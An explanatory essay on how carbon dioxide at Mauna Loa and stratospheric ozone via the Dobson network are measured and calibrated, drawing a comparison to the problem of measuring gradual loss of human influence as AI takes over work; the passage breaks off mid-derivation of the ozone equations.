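# Long-term monitoring of carbon dioxide and ozone, and what a similar record of human influence under AI would require

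## What is measured, and why slow global change is hard to see

Atmospheric monitoring means measuring the air's composition repeatedly over decades, at fixed places and by consistent methods. Two of the longest programmes track carbon dioxide, which warms the Earth's surface, and stratospheric ozone, which protects that surface from ultraviolet light. Both gases make up a tiny fraction of the air, and nobody can see, smell or feel a change in the amount overhead. People know how human activity has altered them through instruments and the work of observers who kept those instruments comparable over decades. This history is also relevant to a newer worry that, as artificial intelligence takes over more of the work, people could lose influence over their economies, governments and cultures just as slowly, with no instrument to show it.

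### What the two gases do

Carbon dioxide lets most sunlight through but absorbs part of the infrared radiation that the warmed surface emits, and it radiates some of that energy back down. More carbon dioxide therefore makes the surface warmer. Burning coal, oil and gas and clearing land add carbon dioxide to the air, while plants and the oceans take some of it up. The Straits Times' *Greenhouse gases hit record highs, further rise expected with El Nino* (2026) reports the latest figures from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations' weather agency. The global average was 426.8 parts per million in 2025, up 2.8 from the year before and about 50% higher than in 1750.

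Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. Near the ground it is a pollutant, but about 90% of it is in the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere that begins about 10 kilometres up, where it absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. If the ozone layer thins, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) lists the consequences as more skin cancer and cataracts, weaker immune systems and damage to crops and ecosystems.

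Whether a gas becomes a local or global problem depends mostly on how long it stays in the air. Winds carry air around a band of latitude in weeks, and air takes about a year to pass between the hemispheres. Smoke falls or washes out long before that, so its effects stay regional. Carbon dioxide does not react away in the air, and the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the synthetic gases that damage ozone, survive for roughly fifty to a hundred years, so these gases spread around the world wherever they are released. The mixing is not quite perfect. Tans and Thoning (2008), in *How CO2 is Measured*, note that the Northern Hemisphere holds more carbon dioxide than the Southern because of fuel burning, and scientists use that small difference to work out where emissions and removals occur.

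Industry used CFCs as spray-can propellants, as refrigerants, in foams and for cleaning. They hardly react with anything near the ground, which made them attractive products and also lets them drift intact into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A free chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, which leaves ordinary oxygen and a molecule of chlorine monoxide. When the chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms pair off and the chlorine is free again:

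Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine therefore acts as a catalyst, and one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a stable compound.

Ozone loss is far worse over Antarctica than elsewhere. In winter, a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps very cold air over the continent, and particles in the clouds that form there convert chlorine and bromine into reactive forms (NOAA, 2026). Loose oxygen atoms are scarce there in early spring, but chlorine monoxide molecules can react with each other instead, and sunlight then releases their chlorine to destroy more ozone. This produces the ozone hole, a region of severe thinning that appears each spring.

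### The terms of measurement

Scientists state the amount of carbon dioxide as a mole fraction, the number of molecules of the gas per million molecules of dry air (ppm). In the middle of 2020 the figure was about 413 ppm. They specify dry air because water vapour dilutes the carbon dioxide. In an example from Tans and Thoning, if water vapour makes up 3% of that same air, the carbon dioxide comes to only 400.6 ppm, although none has been removed. An observer who ignored humidity could therefore be wrong by more than 12 ppm, which equals over four years of growth at the 2025 rate.

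The usual measure of ozone is total column ozone, which is all the ozone in a vertical column of air from the ground to the top of the atmosphere. It is expressed in Dobson units (DU), and 100 DU is equivalent to a layer of pure ozone 1 millimetre thick at standard temperature and pressure. According to NOAA's *How is total ozone distributed over the globe?*, the world average is about 300 DU, or 3 millimetres, and typical values range from 200 to 500 DU. NOAA's observers measured 105 DU above the South Pole on 17 October 2026.

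An instrument's location determines what its readings represent. A baseline site is a measuring station far from local sources, where the air represents a large part of the atmosphere. The best-known example is Mauna Loa in Hawaii. The observatory sits at 3,400 metres on a volcano, surrounded by miles of bare lava, with no vegetation nearby. According to NOAA, it is also above the temperature inversion that separates the cleaner upper air from the more polluted air below.

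Readings from different places and decades are comparable only if they share a calibration scale, the chain of reference standards that ties every instrument's readings to one agreed reference. For carbon dioxide, the chain starts with the WMO's primary standards, which are 15 cylinders of air. These are used to calibrate a second set of cylinders, which is used to calibrate a third, and laboratories around the world calibrate their own gases against the third set.

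The chain can fail slowly through drift, a gradual change in an instrument's response that can be mistaken for a change in the world. A reference gas can cause drift as it is used up. Tans and Thoning report that the carbon dioxide mole fraction in a cylinder tends to change as the pressure falls, so a station that relied on a nearly empty cylinder would record a change in the cylinder as a trend in the air.

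A level shift is a sudden step in a record caused by a change of instrument, site, definition or method. NOAA calculates its global average of carbon dioxide from marine sites, whereas the World Data Centre for Greenhouse Gases also includes continental sites, and its average is about 0.35 ppm higher. A graph that switched from the first series to the second partway through would have a level shift at that point, showing a jump that did not happen in the air. Observers usually guard against this by running the old and new arrangements side by side. When Swiss observers moved the ozone record at Arosa, in the Alps, to nearby Davos, they planned for ten years of overlap between the two sites, according to PMOD/WRC, the Davos observatory that took over the work.

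Showing what caused a measured change, called attribution, is a separate task from showing that the change occurred. In the 1950s the American chemist Charles David Keeling found more carbon dioxide in the air at night than by day. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *The Early Keeling Curve* describes how he traced the extra gas to plants because it contained relatively less carbon-13, a heavier form of carbon, as gas from plant respiration does. He needed a few sets of samples to do this, but attribution on a global scale takes much longer. Ozone in the upper stratosphere began to increase in the late 1990s, but according to NOAA, scientists did not document clear evidence that falling chlorine was the reason until the mid-2010s.

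A faulty measurement can mislead people about the cause of a change as well as its size. In 1958 observers at Dumont d'Urville, a station on the Antarctic coast, used photographic plates to estimate ozone and reported 110 to 120 Dobson units in September and October, about as low as in a modern ozone hole. Some people later took this as evidence that the hole existed before CFCs could have caused it. But other Antarctic stations measured ozone that year with the Dobson spectrophotometer, an optical instrument that compares ultraviolet wavelengths in sunlight, and NOAA reports that their more extensive measurements did not confirm the low values. If the photographic plates had been the only record, the evidence that CFCs caused the hole would have looked weaker than it was.

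### What makes a concern diffuse

A diffuse problem is harder to see than an oil spill, which can be tied to a ship, a date and a shoreline. A diffuse problem has no single victim or location, its change in any one year is smaller than the natural variation, and it is caused by millions of actors who each contribute very little.

Instruments have to detect slow changes despite short-term variation. When Keeling's analyser began work at Mauna Loa in 1958, it first recorded a seasonal cycle. Carbon dioxide rose to a maximum in May and then fell until October, because plants in the Northern Hemisphere take up the gas in summer and return it in winter. That seasonal swing spans about 6 ppm, and the yearly rise at the time was under 1 ppm. Keeling needed the averages for 1959 and 1960 to see the increase clearly.

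The pace of the rise varies too. El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, brings drier weather to many regions and leaves plants less able to absorb carbon dioxide. In its *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2027*, the Met Office expects an exceptionally strong El Niño to push the annual increase towards record levels. A record annual increase alone is therefore poor evidence that people have burned more fuel.

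Ozone is an even clearer case, because two consecutive seasons seemed to show opposite trends. The Antarctic ozone hole of 2025 was among the five weakest since 1992. WMO (2026) put its peak ozone deficit at 36.7 million tons, more than a quarter below the 1990–2010 average. The 2026 hole then averaged 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season, and NOAA ranked it the seventh largest in 48 years. The chemistry had barely changed between the two seasons. Stratospheric chlorine and bromine fell by 18% from their peak in the late 1990s to the end of 2022, which is less than 1% a year. The weather had changed, producing an unusually large and powerful polar vortex in 2026.

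The ozone layer is still recovering over the long term. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research team, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles (about 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres) larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels. That is a difference of some 10 to 20% after a quarter of a century, and one season's winds can easily hide it. Newman also sees the hole's tendency to form later in the season as a sign of healing, but this too varies from year to year, and WMO recorded a relatively early onset in 2025.

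The victims are as hard to identify as the trend. Extra ultraviolet light raises the number of skin cancers in a population, but no doctor can examine a tumour and say that CFCs caused it. Someone who used a spray can in 1975 could not have found a person whom that can had harmed. People who suffer a diffuse harm often do not know about it, and have little reason to complain to those who cause it. Societies usually learn of damage through complaints, lawsuits and newspaper stories, but these work badly for diffuse harms, so societies have to rely more on measurement.

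The ozone hole fits this description only in part. It has a definite place and season, and the loss is very large, from Antarctic spring values of around 300 DU in the 1950s. But it opens over a continent with no permanent residents, and without instruments even a loss of that size could have gone unnoticed for years. The thinning over the latitudes where most people live is much smaller and fully diffuse.

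### A short chronology

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1926 | The physicist Paul Götz begins regular ozone measurements at Arosa |
| July 1957 to December 1958 | Scientists make coordinated observations worldwide during the International Geophysical Year; a global network of ground-based ozone stations starts in 1957 |
| March 1958 | Keeling's analyser at Mauna Loa gives its first reading, 313 ppm |
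| 1974 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland propose that CFCs threaten the ozone layer |
| 1985 | Three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey report the springtime ozone loss in the journal *Nature* |
| 16 September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits CFCs and other ozone-depleting substances |

A baseline has to exist before people know what they will need it for, because nobody can go back and measure the air of an earlier decade. *Stratospheric ozone measurements at Arosa (Switzerland)* (Staehelin, Viatte and colleagues, 2018) dates the first readings there to 1926, before industry had started to produce CFCs and 48 years before anyone suspected them. Academia Raetica's *100 years of ozone measurements* (2026) calls the series, which continues at Davos, the longest continuous record of its kind. Neither Götz at Arosa nor the scientists at the Antarctic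 stations of 1957 were looking for damage from CFCs, but the Antarctic readings gave the scientists of 1985 something to compare with.

### Human influence as a quantity that might change slowly

Human influence here means how much outcomes in an economy, state or culture depend on what people want and do. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose this influence step by step as AI replaces their participation, without a sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the idea and calls for research to estimate how far such a process has gone.

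If they are right, the loss would be diffuse, like the thinning of the ozone layer. It would come from many separate decisions by firms, officials and consumers to hand a task to a machine, most of them sensible on their own. Prosperity could also hide it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a case in which people keep considerable wealth and the economy grows quickly while their share in economic decisions shrinks. They add that the protection people get from being needed, as workers and as taxpayers, is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen a society without it. That is a reason to start measuring now, while people are still needed, much as the early ozone observers recorded the layer before CFCs had damaged it.

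Human influence is harder to define and measure than carbon dioxide, and this is where the comparison between the two is weakest. Deciding what to measure was the easiest part for atmospheric scientists, because a molecule of carbon dioxide is the same in Hawaii as at the South Pole and a laboratory can count it. Influence has no agreed unit, and two careful observers could disagree about whether a manager who approves every recommendation of an AI system still has influence.

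## How the carbon dioxide record at Mauna Loa is made

The analyser at Mauna Loa produces an electrical signal. Observers convert it to parts per million by comparing the outside air with cylinders of air whose carbon dioxide content they already know. The record can only be as accurate as those known values, so much of the work behind it goes into establishing them.

### From the intake to a number

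Air enters at the top of a 38-metre tower beside the observatory, high enough to keep the station's own emissions out of the sample. Two lines carry it down, so a leak in one makes its readings differ from the other's. NOAA reports the mole fraction of carbon dioxide in dry air, so the air then passes through a cold trap, where its water vapour freezes onto the walls.

Until April 2019 the dried air went on to an infrared analyser. *How we measure background CO2 levels on Mauna Loa* (Tans and Thoning, 2008) describes its core as a small cylindrical cell with a window at each end. Infrared light enters through one window, the carbon dioxide in the cell absorbs part of it, and a detector behind the other window converts the rest into a voltage.

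The absorption depends on the number of carbon dioxide molecules in the cell, which can change even when the mole fraction does not. If the pressure rises or the temperature falls, more air fits into the cell and the analyser registers more carbon dioxide. Observers can either hold temperature, pressure and flow extremely steady, or control them less tightly and recalibrate often. NOAA recalibrated the infrared analyser every hour.

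Each hour began with 25 minutes of air from the first line and 20 minutes from the second. Three reference gases followed, for five minutes each. In Tans and Thoning's example, these contained 389.72, 379.93 and 370.50 ppm. After every switch, the old gas takes time to flush out and the tube walls take time to adjust, so the observers ignored the first minutes and used only the last two minutes of each reference. The detector becomes slightly less sensitive as carbon dioxide increases, so they fitted a quadratic curve through the three reference voltages and read the value for the outside air off that curve.

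The arithmetic is easier to follow with two references and a straight line. Suppose that cylinders of 400 and 440 ppm give 1.00 and 1.40 volts, and that the outside air gives 1.31 volts. Then the air contains

400 + (1.31 − 1.00) × (440 − 400) / (1.40 − 1.00) = 431 ppm

Now suppose that the upper cylinder really holds 441 ppm and nobody knows it. The true value for the air is

400 + 0.31 × 41 / 0.40 ≈ 431.8 ppm

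and the published figure is about 0.8 ppm too low. The sample lies 31/40 of the way from the lower reference to the upper one, so it takes on 31/40 of the upper cylinder's error.

The Met Office's *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2026* put the rise in the annual average from 2025 to 2026 at 2.37 ppm, so this one bad cylinder would cause an error equal to a third of a year's growth. In the 1960s the same error would have equalled a whole year's growth, which averaged 0.8 ppm in that decade according to dpa-AFX's *Record CO2 Levels To Impact World For Centuries* (2026). If observers used the same faulty cylinder for decades, all their values would be too low by a similar amount, and the measured rise would still be nearly correct. The danger is greater if a cylinder changes while it is in use, which produces drift, or if observers replace a faulty cylinder with a sound one, which produces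 a level shift.

Observers look for such faults with a target gas, a cylinder whose content they know accurately but run through the system as if it were unknown. In the example above, a target of 435 ppm would come out at about 434.1, showing that something was wrong with the references. NOAA ran its target every 25 hours, so the test fell one hour later each day and eventually covered every hour of the day. Observers could therefore soon detect even a fault that occurred only in the heat of the afternoon.

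### What the laser changed

In April 2019 NOAA replaced the infrared analyser with one that uses cavity ring-down spectroscopy. A laser sends light into a chamber between highly reflective mirrors and then switches off. The light bounces between the mirrors while a little of it leaks out, and its intensity falls exponentially. Carbon dioxide in the chamber makes it fall faster. The analyser times this decay at a wavelength that carbon dioxide absorbs and at one that it does not, and the difference between the two times gives the amount of the gas. A slightly weaker laser pulse decays at the same rate, so the method is less affected by changes in the light source than one that depends on brightness.

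NOAA also rearranged the calibration. Tans and Thoning, in their 2020 update, explain that the system now runs a single reference gas, called R0, for five minutes every hour. About every two weeks, observers compare R0 with five standards of well-known content. From those comparisons they work out a formula of the form

mole fraction = c₀ + c₁Δ + c₂Δ²

where Δ is the difference between the reading for the sample and the reading for R0. A short-term drift in the analyser shifts both readings together and largely cancels out. Observers do not even need to know how much carbon dioxide R0 contains, and they save the expensive standards by using them once a fortnight instead of every hour. There are now two target gases, one close to the outside air and one higher, which alternate every 11 hours.

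In 2020 the five standards ranged from about 350 to 430 ppm. Air at the seasonal peak now exceeds 430 ppm, so the range of such a set has to rise as the atmospheric concentration does.

A new type of instrument could easily have left a step in the record. Both analysers are calibrated against the same family of reference gases to protect against this. Tans and Thoning write in the earlier version of their account that the choice of measurement method is mostly a matter of convenience, but that the results depend very strongly on the reference mixtures.

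### Choosing the hours that count

Mauna Loa is an active volcano, and the carbon dioxide it gives off contaminates some of the readings. *Atmospheric carbon dioxide variations at Mauna Loa Observatory, Hawaii* (Keeling, Bacastow and colleagues, 1976) attributes irregular bursts of high values at night to a line of vents about 4 kilometres upslope. Gas from vents that close has no time to mix evenly into the air, so the readings fluctuate, whereas air that has travelled over the Pacific for days gives nearly steady readings. The observers can therefore recognise volcanic gas by the fluctuations and exclude the affected readings.

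Plants cause a less obvious problem. During the day the sun warms the mountainside and air flows up it over the lower forests, where photosynthesis removes some of the carbon dioxide. Keeling and colleagues found that the afternoon values fell by about 1 ppm on average, and by as much as 5 ppm on some summer days. After sunset the wind turns and brings down cleaner air from above.

Visitors also disturbed the measurements. After workers finished a paved road to the station in July 1969, large midday peaks became much more common. They were especially high during the first three days of January 1971, when the observatory held an open house and many people drove up. In March 1971 the observatory put a locked chain across the road half a kilometre from the air intakes, and the number of large peaks dropped sharply.

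NOAA now applies fixed rules and marks each hour that fails one of them with a letter. Tans and Thoning list the results for 2014:

| Mark | Reason | Hours in 2014 | Share of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Background air | 3,323 | 37.9% |
| U | Between 11 a.m. and 7 p.m., when upslope air is likely | 2,680 | 30.6% |
| D | More than 0.25 ppm away from the neighbouring hour | 1,063 | 12.1% |
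| V | Standard deviation within the hour above 0.30 ppm | 578 | 6.6% |
| S | A single steady hour with marked hours on both sides | 232 | 2.6% |
| N | No other good data within about eight hours | 34 | 0.4% |
| Asterisk or I | No valid air measurement, for example during calibration or a pump fault | 858 | 9.8% |

On average, the selection keeps only about nine hours a day. A rule that keeps steady values and drops unsteady ones could in principle remove something real, and an outsider might suspect the observers of choosing the hours they like. NOAA therefore publishes the marked hours along with the rest, so that anyone can make a different selection. Scripps selects hours differently, and its monthly averages are very close to NOAA's.

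NOAA then averages the good hours into a daily value and the daily values into a monthly one. A day without good hours gets no value, and a recent daily value can still change because NOAA also checks whether steady conditions persist into the following days, according to NOAA's *Trends in CO2, CH4, N2O, SF6*. If a whole month is missing, NOAA estimates it by adding the usual seasonal departure for that month to the long-term trend, according to file notes reproduced by DataHub, a website that republishes public data.

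### From the working cylinders to the manometer

NOAA's laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, assigns the values of the cylinders on the mountain. An analyser there compares them with secondary standards, which last three to five years and are themselves compared with the primary standards twice a year. These comparisons are quick and usually repeatable to within 0.01 or 0.02 ppm. The laboratory uses the primary standards as little as possible so that each one can build up a history over several decades.

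A chain of comparisons between cylinders has to start with one whose carbon dioxide content is measured without relying on another gas. NOAA does this with a manometer, which measures the pressure of a gas in a known volume. In the procedure Tans and Thoning describe, the operators let air from a primary standard into a closed volume of about 6 litres, wait for it to settle, and measure its pressure and temperature. They then pass all of it slowly over a trap cooled with liquid nitrogen, where the carbon dioxide freezes together with nitrous oxide and a trace of water while the rest of the air flows on. After removing the water, they transfer the other two gases to a volume of about 10 cubic centimetres and measure pressure and temperature again.

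In both volumes, the amount of gas *n* follows from

*n* = *pV* / (*ZRT*)

where *p* is the pressure, *V* the volume, *T* the temperature, *R* the gas constant, and *Z* a correction for the way real gases depart from the ideal gas law. Dividing the second amount by the first gives the mole fraction. The small second volume makes the measurement practical. If the air started at one atmosphere and contained 400 ppm, the separated carbon dioxide would exert only 0.0004 atmospheres in the 6-litre volume, but about 0.24 atmospheres in the 10-cubic-centimetre one. The operators measure the nitrous oxide separately and subtract it.

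One round of these measurements takes two to three months, and the operators measure each primary standard three times. Tans and Thoning put the accuracy of the resulting scale at 0.10 ppm, compared with 0.07 ppm in the earlier version. As a check, other laboratories made mixtures by weighing pure carbon dioxide and air free of it, and their results were compatible with this estimate.

The carbon dioxide concentration in a cylinder can drift, so NOAA recalls each cylinder for a second calibration while about a fifth of the gas is left. If the concentration has changed, staff use the stored readings to recalculate the air measurements that depended on it. Switching from steel to aluminium cylinders greatly reduced the drift.

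Scripps kept the WMO's standards before NOAA took over in the mid-1990s. A change of laboratory can also cause a level shift, so the two laboratories guarded against one by measuring the same 15 cylinders. According to NOAA's *Carbon Dioxide Standards and Reference Gas Calibrations*, NOAA staff made 65 determinations with their own manometer in 1996 and early 1997. For the ten cylinders between 304 and 396 ppm, a range that covered the outside air of the time, the two laboratories' averages differed by at most 0.18 ppm. The gap was 0.57 ppm at 453 ppm, but the air at Mauna Loa was far below that level.

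### What happens to old data when the scale changes

Every published value depends on the manometer, so an error there affects all of them. *Revision of the World Meteorological Organization Global Atmosphere Watch (WMO/GAW) CO2 calibration scale* (Hall, Crotwell and colleagues, 2021) identified two errors. NOAA had used a wrong value for one of the numbers that describe how carbon dioxide departs from the ideal gas law, and the manometer's materials had taken up a little of the gas during the measurements. Correcting both raised the scale by 0.18 ppm at 400 ppm. That is more than the 0.10 ppm accuracy Tans and Thoning had given, so their estimate looks somewhat optimistic.

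The revised scale, X2019, uses 19 primary standards instead of 15 and extends to 800 ppm. NOAA applied it retroactively to all its calibrations, which changed the best estimates of how much carbon dioxide the old air samples contained. Because the staff had kept the original readings, they could recalculate the series from the beginning. If a laboratory applied the new scale only to new measurements, its record would jump by about 0.18 ppm on the day of the change, so NOAA asked laboratories to keep each record entirely on one scale and state which one. It maintained the old scale until the end of 2022 to give them time to switch, and published a conversion formula for combining records on different scales.

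Scripps maintains a separate scale, which it also revised, after reassessing the volumes in its manometer. The change lowered recent values from the analyser at Mauna Loa by 0.08 ppm and raised recent values from flasks by 0.24 ppm, according to the Scripps CO2 Program's *Atmospheric CO2 Data*. The flasks are glass containers of air that Scripps analyses in California. Walker and Keeling (2021), in *Special considerations for updating the primary in situ Mauna Loa record to the X12 scale*, explain that the change affected only data after 1974.

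The largest correction came much earlier. Scripps had made its first reference gases by mixing carbon dioxide with pure nitrogen, because the staff feared that oxygen might degrade the mixture over time. In the early 1970s they compared several types of infrared analyser, and the results disagreed. It turned out that the oxygen in air affects how strongly carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light, so an analyser responds differently to air than to a nitrogen mixture with the same carbon dioxide content. Keeling and colleagues measured the effect as 3.89 ppm for a gas of 320 ppm at sea level, and added about 0.44 ppm for the lower air pressure at Mauna Loa.

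They also found that the reference gases had drifted by 0.060 ppm a year. They corrected for this with

*J*′ = *J* − 1.050 + 0.060*t*

where *J* is the value on the original scale and *t* is the number of years since the start of 1957. The drift looks tiny, but it adds up. With all the corrections applied, an original value of 320 at Mauna Loa meant 323.12 ppm in July 1960 and 323.74 ppm in July 1970. Without the drift correction, Scripps would have underestimated the rise over those ten years by about 0.6 ppm.

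The corrections raised the early data by roughly 3 ppm. The commonly quoted first reading, 313 ppm in March 1958, appears to be on the original scale. If so, subtracting it from a modern value overstates the increase since then by about 3 ppm.

### What Keeling found, and why precision mattered

When Keeling started at the California Institute of Technology in 1953, there were few measurements of carbon dioxide in the air, and they varied widely. Ellen Viste of the Bjerknes Centre for Climate Research writes in *Counting his years in CO2* (2026) that the amount seemed to change with place and time, and that disturbances made the measurements unrepresentative of the whole globe. Keeling had built a manometer to study carbon in river water, and he also used it to measure air. He sampled around the clock at Big Sur on the Californian coast, in the rainforest of the Olympic Peninsula and in mountain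 forests in Arizona. The night values varied, but the afternoon values were about 310 ppm everywhere he sampled.

A book on meteorology gave him the explanation. On a sunny afternoon the air near the ground mixes with the air far above it, so a sample represents a large part of the hemisphere. At night the air near the ground is still, and gas from plants and soil collects in it. (On the slope of Mauna Loa the good hours are the other way round, because there the afternoon wind brings up air from the forests and the night wind brings clean air down.)

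In *The Mauna Loa Carbon Dioxide Record*, Sundquist and Keeling (2009) attribute the scatter in the older figures to the wet chemical methods of the time, which were much less accurate than the manometer. Eric Sundquist worked at the US Geological Survey, and Ralph Keeling, Charles David Keeling's son, now runs the Scripps programme. They argue that the elder Keeling learned from these first measurements that the Earth might behave with surprising regularity, and that only very accurate measurements would reveal it.

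Measuring carbon dioxide to a tenth of a part per million would have seemed a waste of effort to people who believed the older figures, which showed it varying by large amounts from place to place. Roger Revelle, who brought Keeling to Scripps, wanted large surveys about every ten years. Harry Wexler of the US Weather Bureau suggested continuous measurements at Mauna Loa and in Antarctica. In his proposals of 1956 and 1957, Keeling asked for much of the money to be spent on infrared analysers and a calibration laboratory.

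A survey every ten years could eventually have detected the rise, since the difference between surveys would have been about 10 ppm. But it would have missed the seasonal cycle and might have confused it with the long-term rise. With a seasonal swing of 6 ppm, a survey in May followed by another in October ten years later would have missed more than half of the increase. Chemical methods with errors of several ppm would have done no better, however often Keeling used them.

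The infrared analyser had a standard deviation of about 0.3 ppm for a single comparison between air and a reference gas, and less than 0.1 ppm for a daily average. This precision makes a yearly rise of just under 1 ppm visible within two or three years. Keeling was still anxious in the first year, because values at Mauna Loa changed unexpectedly and power cuts stopped the analyser for weeks at a time, while readings from Antarctica stayed fairly steady. If his reference gases had been less reliable, he would have had good reason to blame the instrument. In the second year, the values rose and fell at the same times of year as in the first.

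Keeling published both findings in *The Concentration and Isotopic Abundances of Carbon Dioxide in the Atmosphere* (1960). Every location in the Northern Hemisphere had a seasonal cycle, which was larger farther north, but the southern data showed none. The carbon isotopes in air from the Pacific coast of the United States matched those of land plants. He therefore attributed the cycle to plants, and its absence in the south to the smaller area of vegetation there, but called these conclusions tentative because he had few isotope measurements.

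Wherever there was more than a year of data, the average carbon dioxide concentration was higher in the second year than in the first. It rose by about 1.3 ppm a year at the South Pole, which had the longest record, and by between 0.5 and 1.2 ppm a year over the North Pacific.

The South Pole figure was almost the same as the 1.4 ppm a year that fossil fuels would add if all of the carbon dioxide stayed in the air. Keeling warned against concluding that the oceans absorbed nothing, because the seasonal cycle was several times larger than the yearly rise, and a small change in the plants could have hidden what the oceans took up. Within five years he and his colleagues had a longer record, which showed that the air was gaining only about half of what industry emitted. The first two years of data were very good and had shown that carbon dioxide was rising, but they were misleading about how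 much of the emissions stayed in the air.

The 1960 paper contained the 3 ppm error from the nitrogen mixtures, but the error did not undermine either finding. The cycle and the rise are both differences between readings, and an error that is nearly the same in every reading almost cancels when one reading is subtracted from another. Keeling needed consistent instruments from the start, but he could work out the true level later.

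### Two laboratories on one mountain

NOAA started its own measurements at Mauna Loa in May 1974, while Scripps continued to take measurements there. Officials in Washington spent years trying to end this duplication and move the work to NOAA. Keeling replied that NOAA's programme might one day have problems, and that the record was important enough to justify "two parallel sets of measurements" at one site.

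A separate measurement of the same air is also needed to detect faults that a target gas can miss. The target gas tests the analyser and its references, but it cannot reveal a fault in the intake line and may not reveal one in the dryer. NOAA therefore also fills pairs of glass flasks at Mauna Loa every week. One set is filled from the analyser's own intake line. A worker fills the other with a battery-powered pump out on the lava, away from the buildings. According to Tans and Thoning, the first set differs from the analyser by 0.08 ppm on average and the second by 0.12 ppm.

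Flask samples can also become contaminated. Scripps once found that samples from Antarctica were changing in storage because strong sunlight broke down the grease on the stopcocks, which altered the gas inside. Samplers could also contaminate the air with their breath, so Scripps told those at the South Pole to wait for a wind of at least 5 knots, breathe out, take a small breath and hold it, and then walk ten steps into the wind before filling the flask.

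Comparing NOAA's record with Scripps's tests more than the flasks do, because Scripps uses a different analyser, its own manometer and its own rules for choosing background air. Tans and Thoning report an average difference of 0.07 ppm between the monthly values for 1974 to 2019. The earlier version of their account gives 0.04 ppm for 1974 to 2004, with a standard deviation of 0.12 ppm for the difference between annual averages. According to the notes on DataHub, NOAA estimates the uncertainty in an annual average from this kind of variation. The uncertainty published with each annual value therefore measures how closely the two groups agree.

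Agreement between the Scripps and NOAA records is weaker evidence of their accuracy for the early decades than for recent ones. Until the mid-1990s Scripps kept the WMO standards on which NOAA's values presumably depended, so an error in those standards could have appeared in both records. Both groups also measure on the same mountain, so a local influence that neither group's selection rules removed would affect both records equally. Comparison with stations elsewhere is the best protection against that, and Keeling compared Mauna Loa with Antarctica from the start.

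The 2021 scale revisions raised NOAA's values and slightly lowered the recent Scripps values from Mauna Loa. The comparison for 1974 to 2019 predates these revisions, so its average gap of 0.07 ppm is no longer a reliable guide to the present gap. CO2.earth's *Mauna Loa CO2* lists 424.55 ppm from NOAA and 424.34 ppm from Scripps for February 2024, and 427.09 ppm and 427.01 ppm for February 2025.

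UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026) reports that in May 2026, the month of the seasonal peak, Scripps measured 432.00 ppm and NOAA 432.3 ppm. The difference of 0.3 ppm is larger than the 0.2 ppm accuracy that Tans and Thoning claim for the measurements in general, although comparing a single month is a strict test of that accuracy. Both laboratories found an increase of 1.8 ppm since May 2025.

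The seasonal decline had begun by July, when the average was 429.12 ppm, compared with 427.87 ppm in July 2025, according to NOAA's *Trends in CO2*. These two monthly increases are smaller than the 2.37 ppm rise that the Met Office forecast for the annual average, which also depends on the other ten months. The rise has become much faster over the decades. dpa-AFX reports that the global average grew by 2.4 ppm a year between 2011 and 2020, three times the 1960s rate, and by 3.5 ppm between 2023 and 2024, during a strong El Niño.

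## How the Dobson network measures the ozone layer

Observers on the ground measure the ozone layer by how much ultraviolet sunlight it absorbs. They cannot pump the ozone through a tube and compare it with air from a cylinder, as they do with carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa, because most of it lies about 20 kilometres overhead. Their instrument, the Dobson spectrophotometer, is named after Gordon Dobson, the Oxford physicist who developed it in the 1920s. Stations around the world still use it.

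### Matching two beams of sunlight

Ozone absorbs short ultraviolet wavelengths much more strongly than slightly longer ones. *Operations Handbook* (Komhyr and Evans, 2008), the WMO's manual for Dobson observers, describes a pair of wavelengths called A, at about 305.5 and 325.4 nanometres. Ozone absorbs the first strongly and barely affects the second. Above the atmosphere, the ratio of their intensities is practically constant. The more ozone the sunlight then passes through, the weaker the shorter wavelength becomes relative to the longer one.

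Inside the instrument, a prism spreads the sunlight into its colours and slits pick out the two wavelengths. The longer one arrives brighter, so it passes through an optical wedge, a coated quartz plate that lets through less light towards one end. A rotating wheel lets the two beams fall in turn on a single detector. As long as one beam is brighter, the detector's current pulsates and a needle moves away from zero. The observer turns a dial, which shifts the wedge, until the needle returns to zero. The dial's position shows how much the longer wavelength had to be dimmed to match the shorter one, and a table converts this into a ratio of intensities.

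The detector only has to show whether the two beams are equally bright. If it slowly becomes less sensitive, both beams are affected equally and the balance point stays the same. An instrument that measured the brightness of each beam separately would need a much steadier detector.

### From the ratio to Dobson units

When light passes through an absorbing gas, each equal layer removes the same fraction of what is left, so the logarithm of the intensity falls in a straight line with the amount of gas. Air molecules and haze also remove light, by scattering it. For the shorter wavelength this gives

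log *I* = log *I*₀ − α*X*μ − β*m*(*p*/*p*₀) − δ sec *Z*

*I* is the intensity at the ground and *I*₀ the intensity above the atmosphere. *X* is the total column ozone, expressed as the thickness in centimetres of a layer of pure ozone, and α is the fall in log *I* that one centimetre of ozone causes. β and δ are the corresponding coefficients for scattering by air molecules and by haze. *Z* is the sun's angle from the vertical, *p* the air pressure at the station and *p*₀ the pressure at sea level.

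The two remaining symbols, μ and *m*, describe the slanting path of the sunlight. Each is the length of the path compared with a vertical one, μ through the ozone layer and *m* through the atmosphere as a whole. With the sun overhead both equal 1, and they grow as it sinks. Observers calculate μ from

μ = (*R* + *h*) / √[(*R* + *h*)² − (*R* + *r*)² sin² *Z*]

where *R* is the Earth's radius, *r* the height of the station and *h* the height of the ozone layer, which the handbook puts at 26 kilometres over the equator and 17 near the poles.

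The longer wavelength obeys the same law with its own values, marked with a prime (′). Subtracting one equation from the other gives a quantity that observers call *N*:

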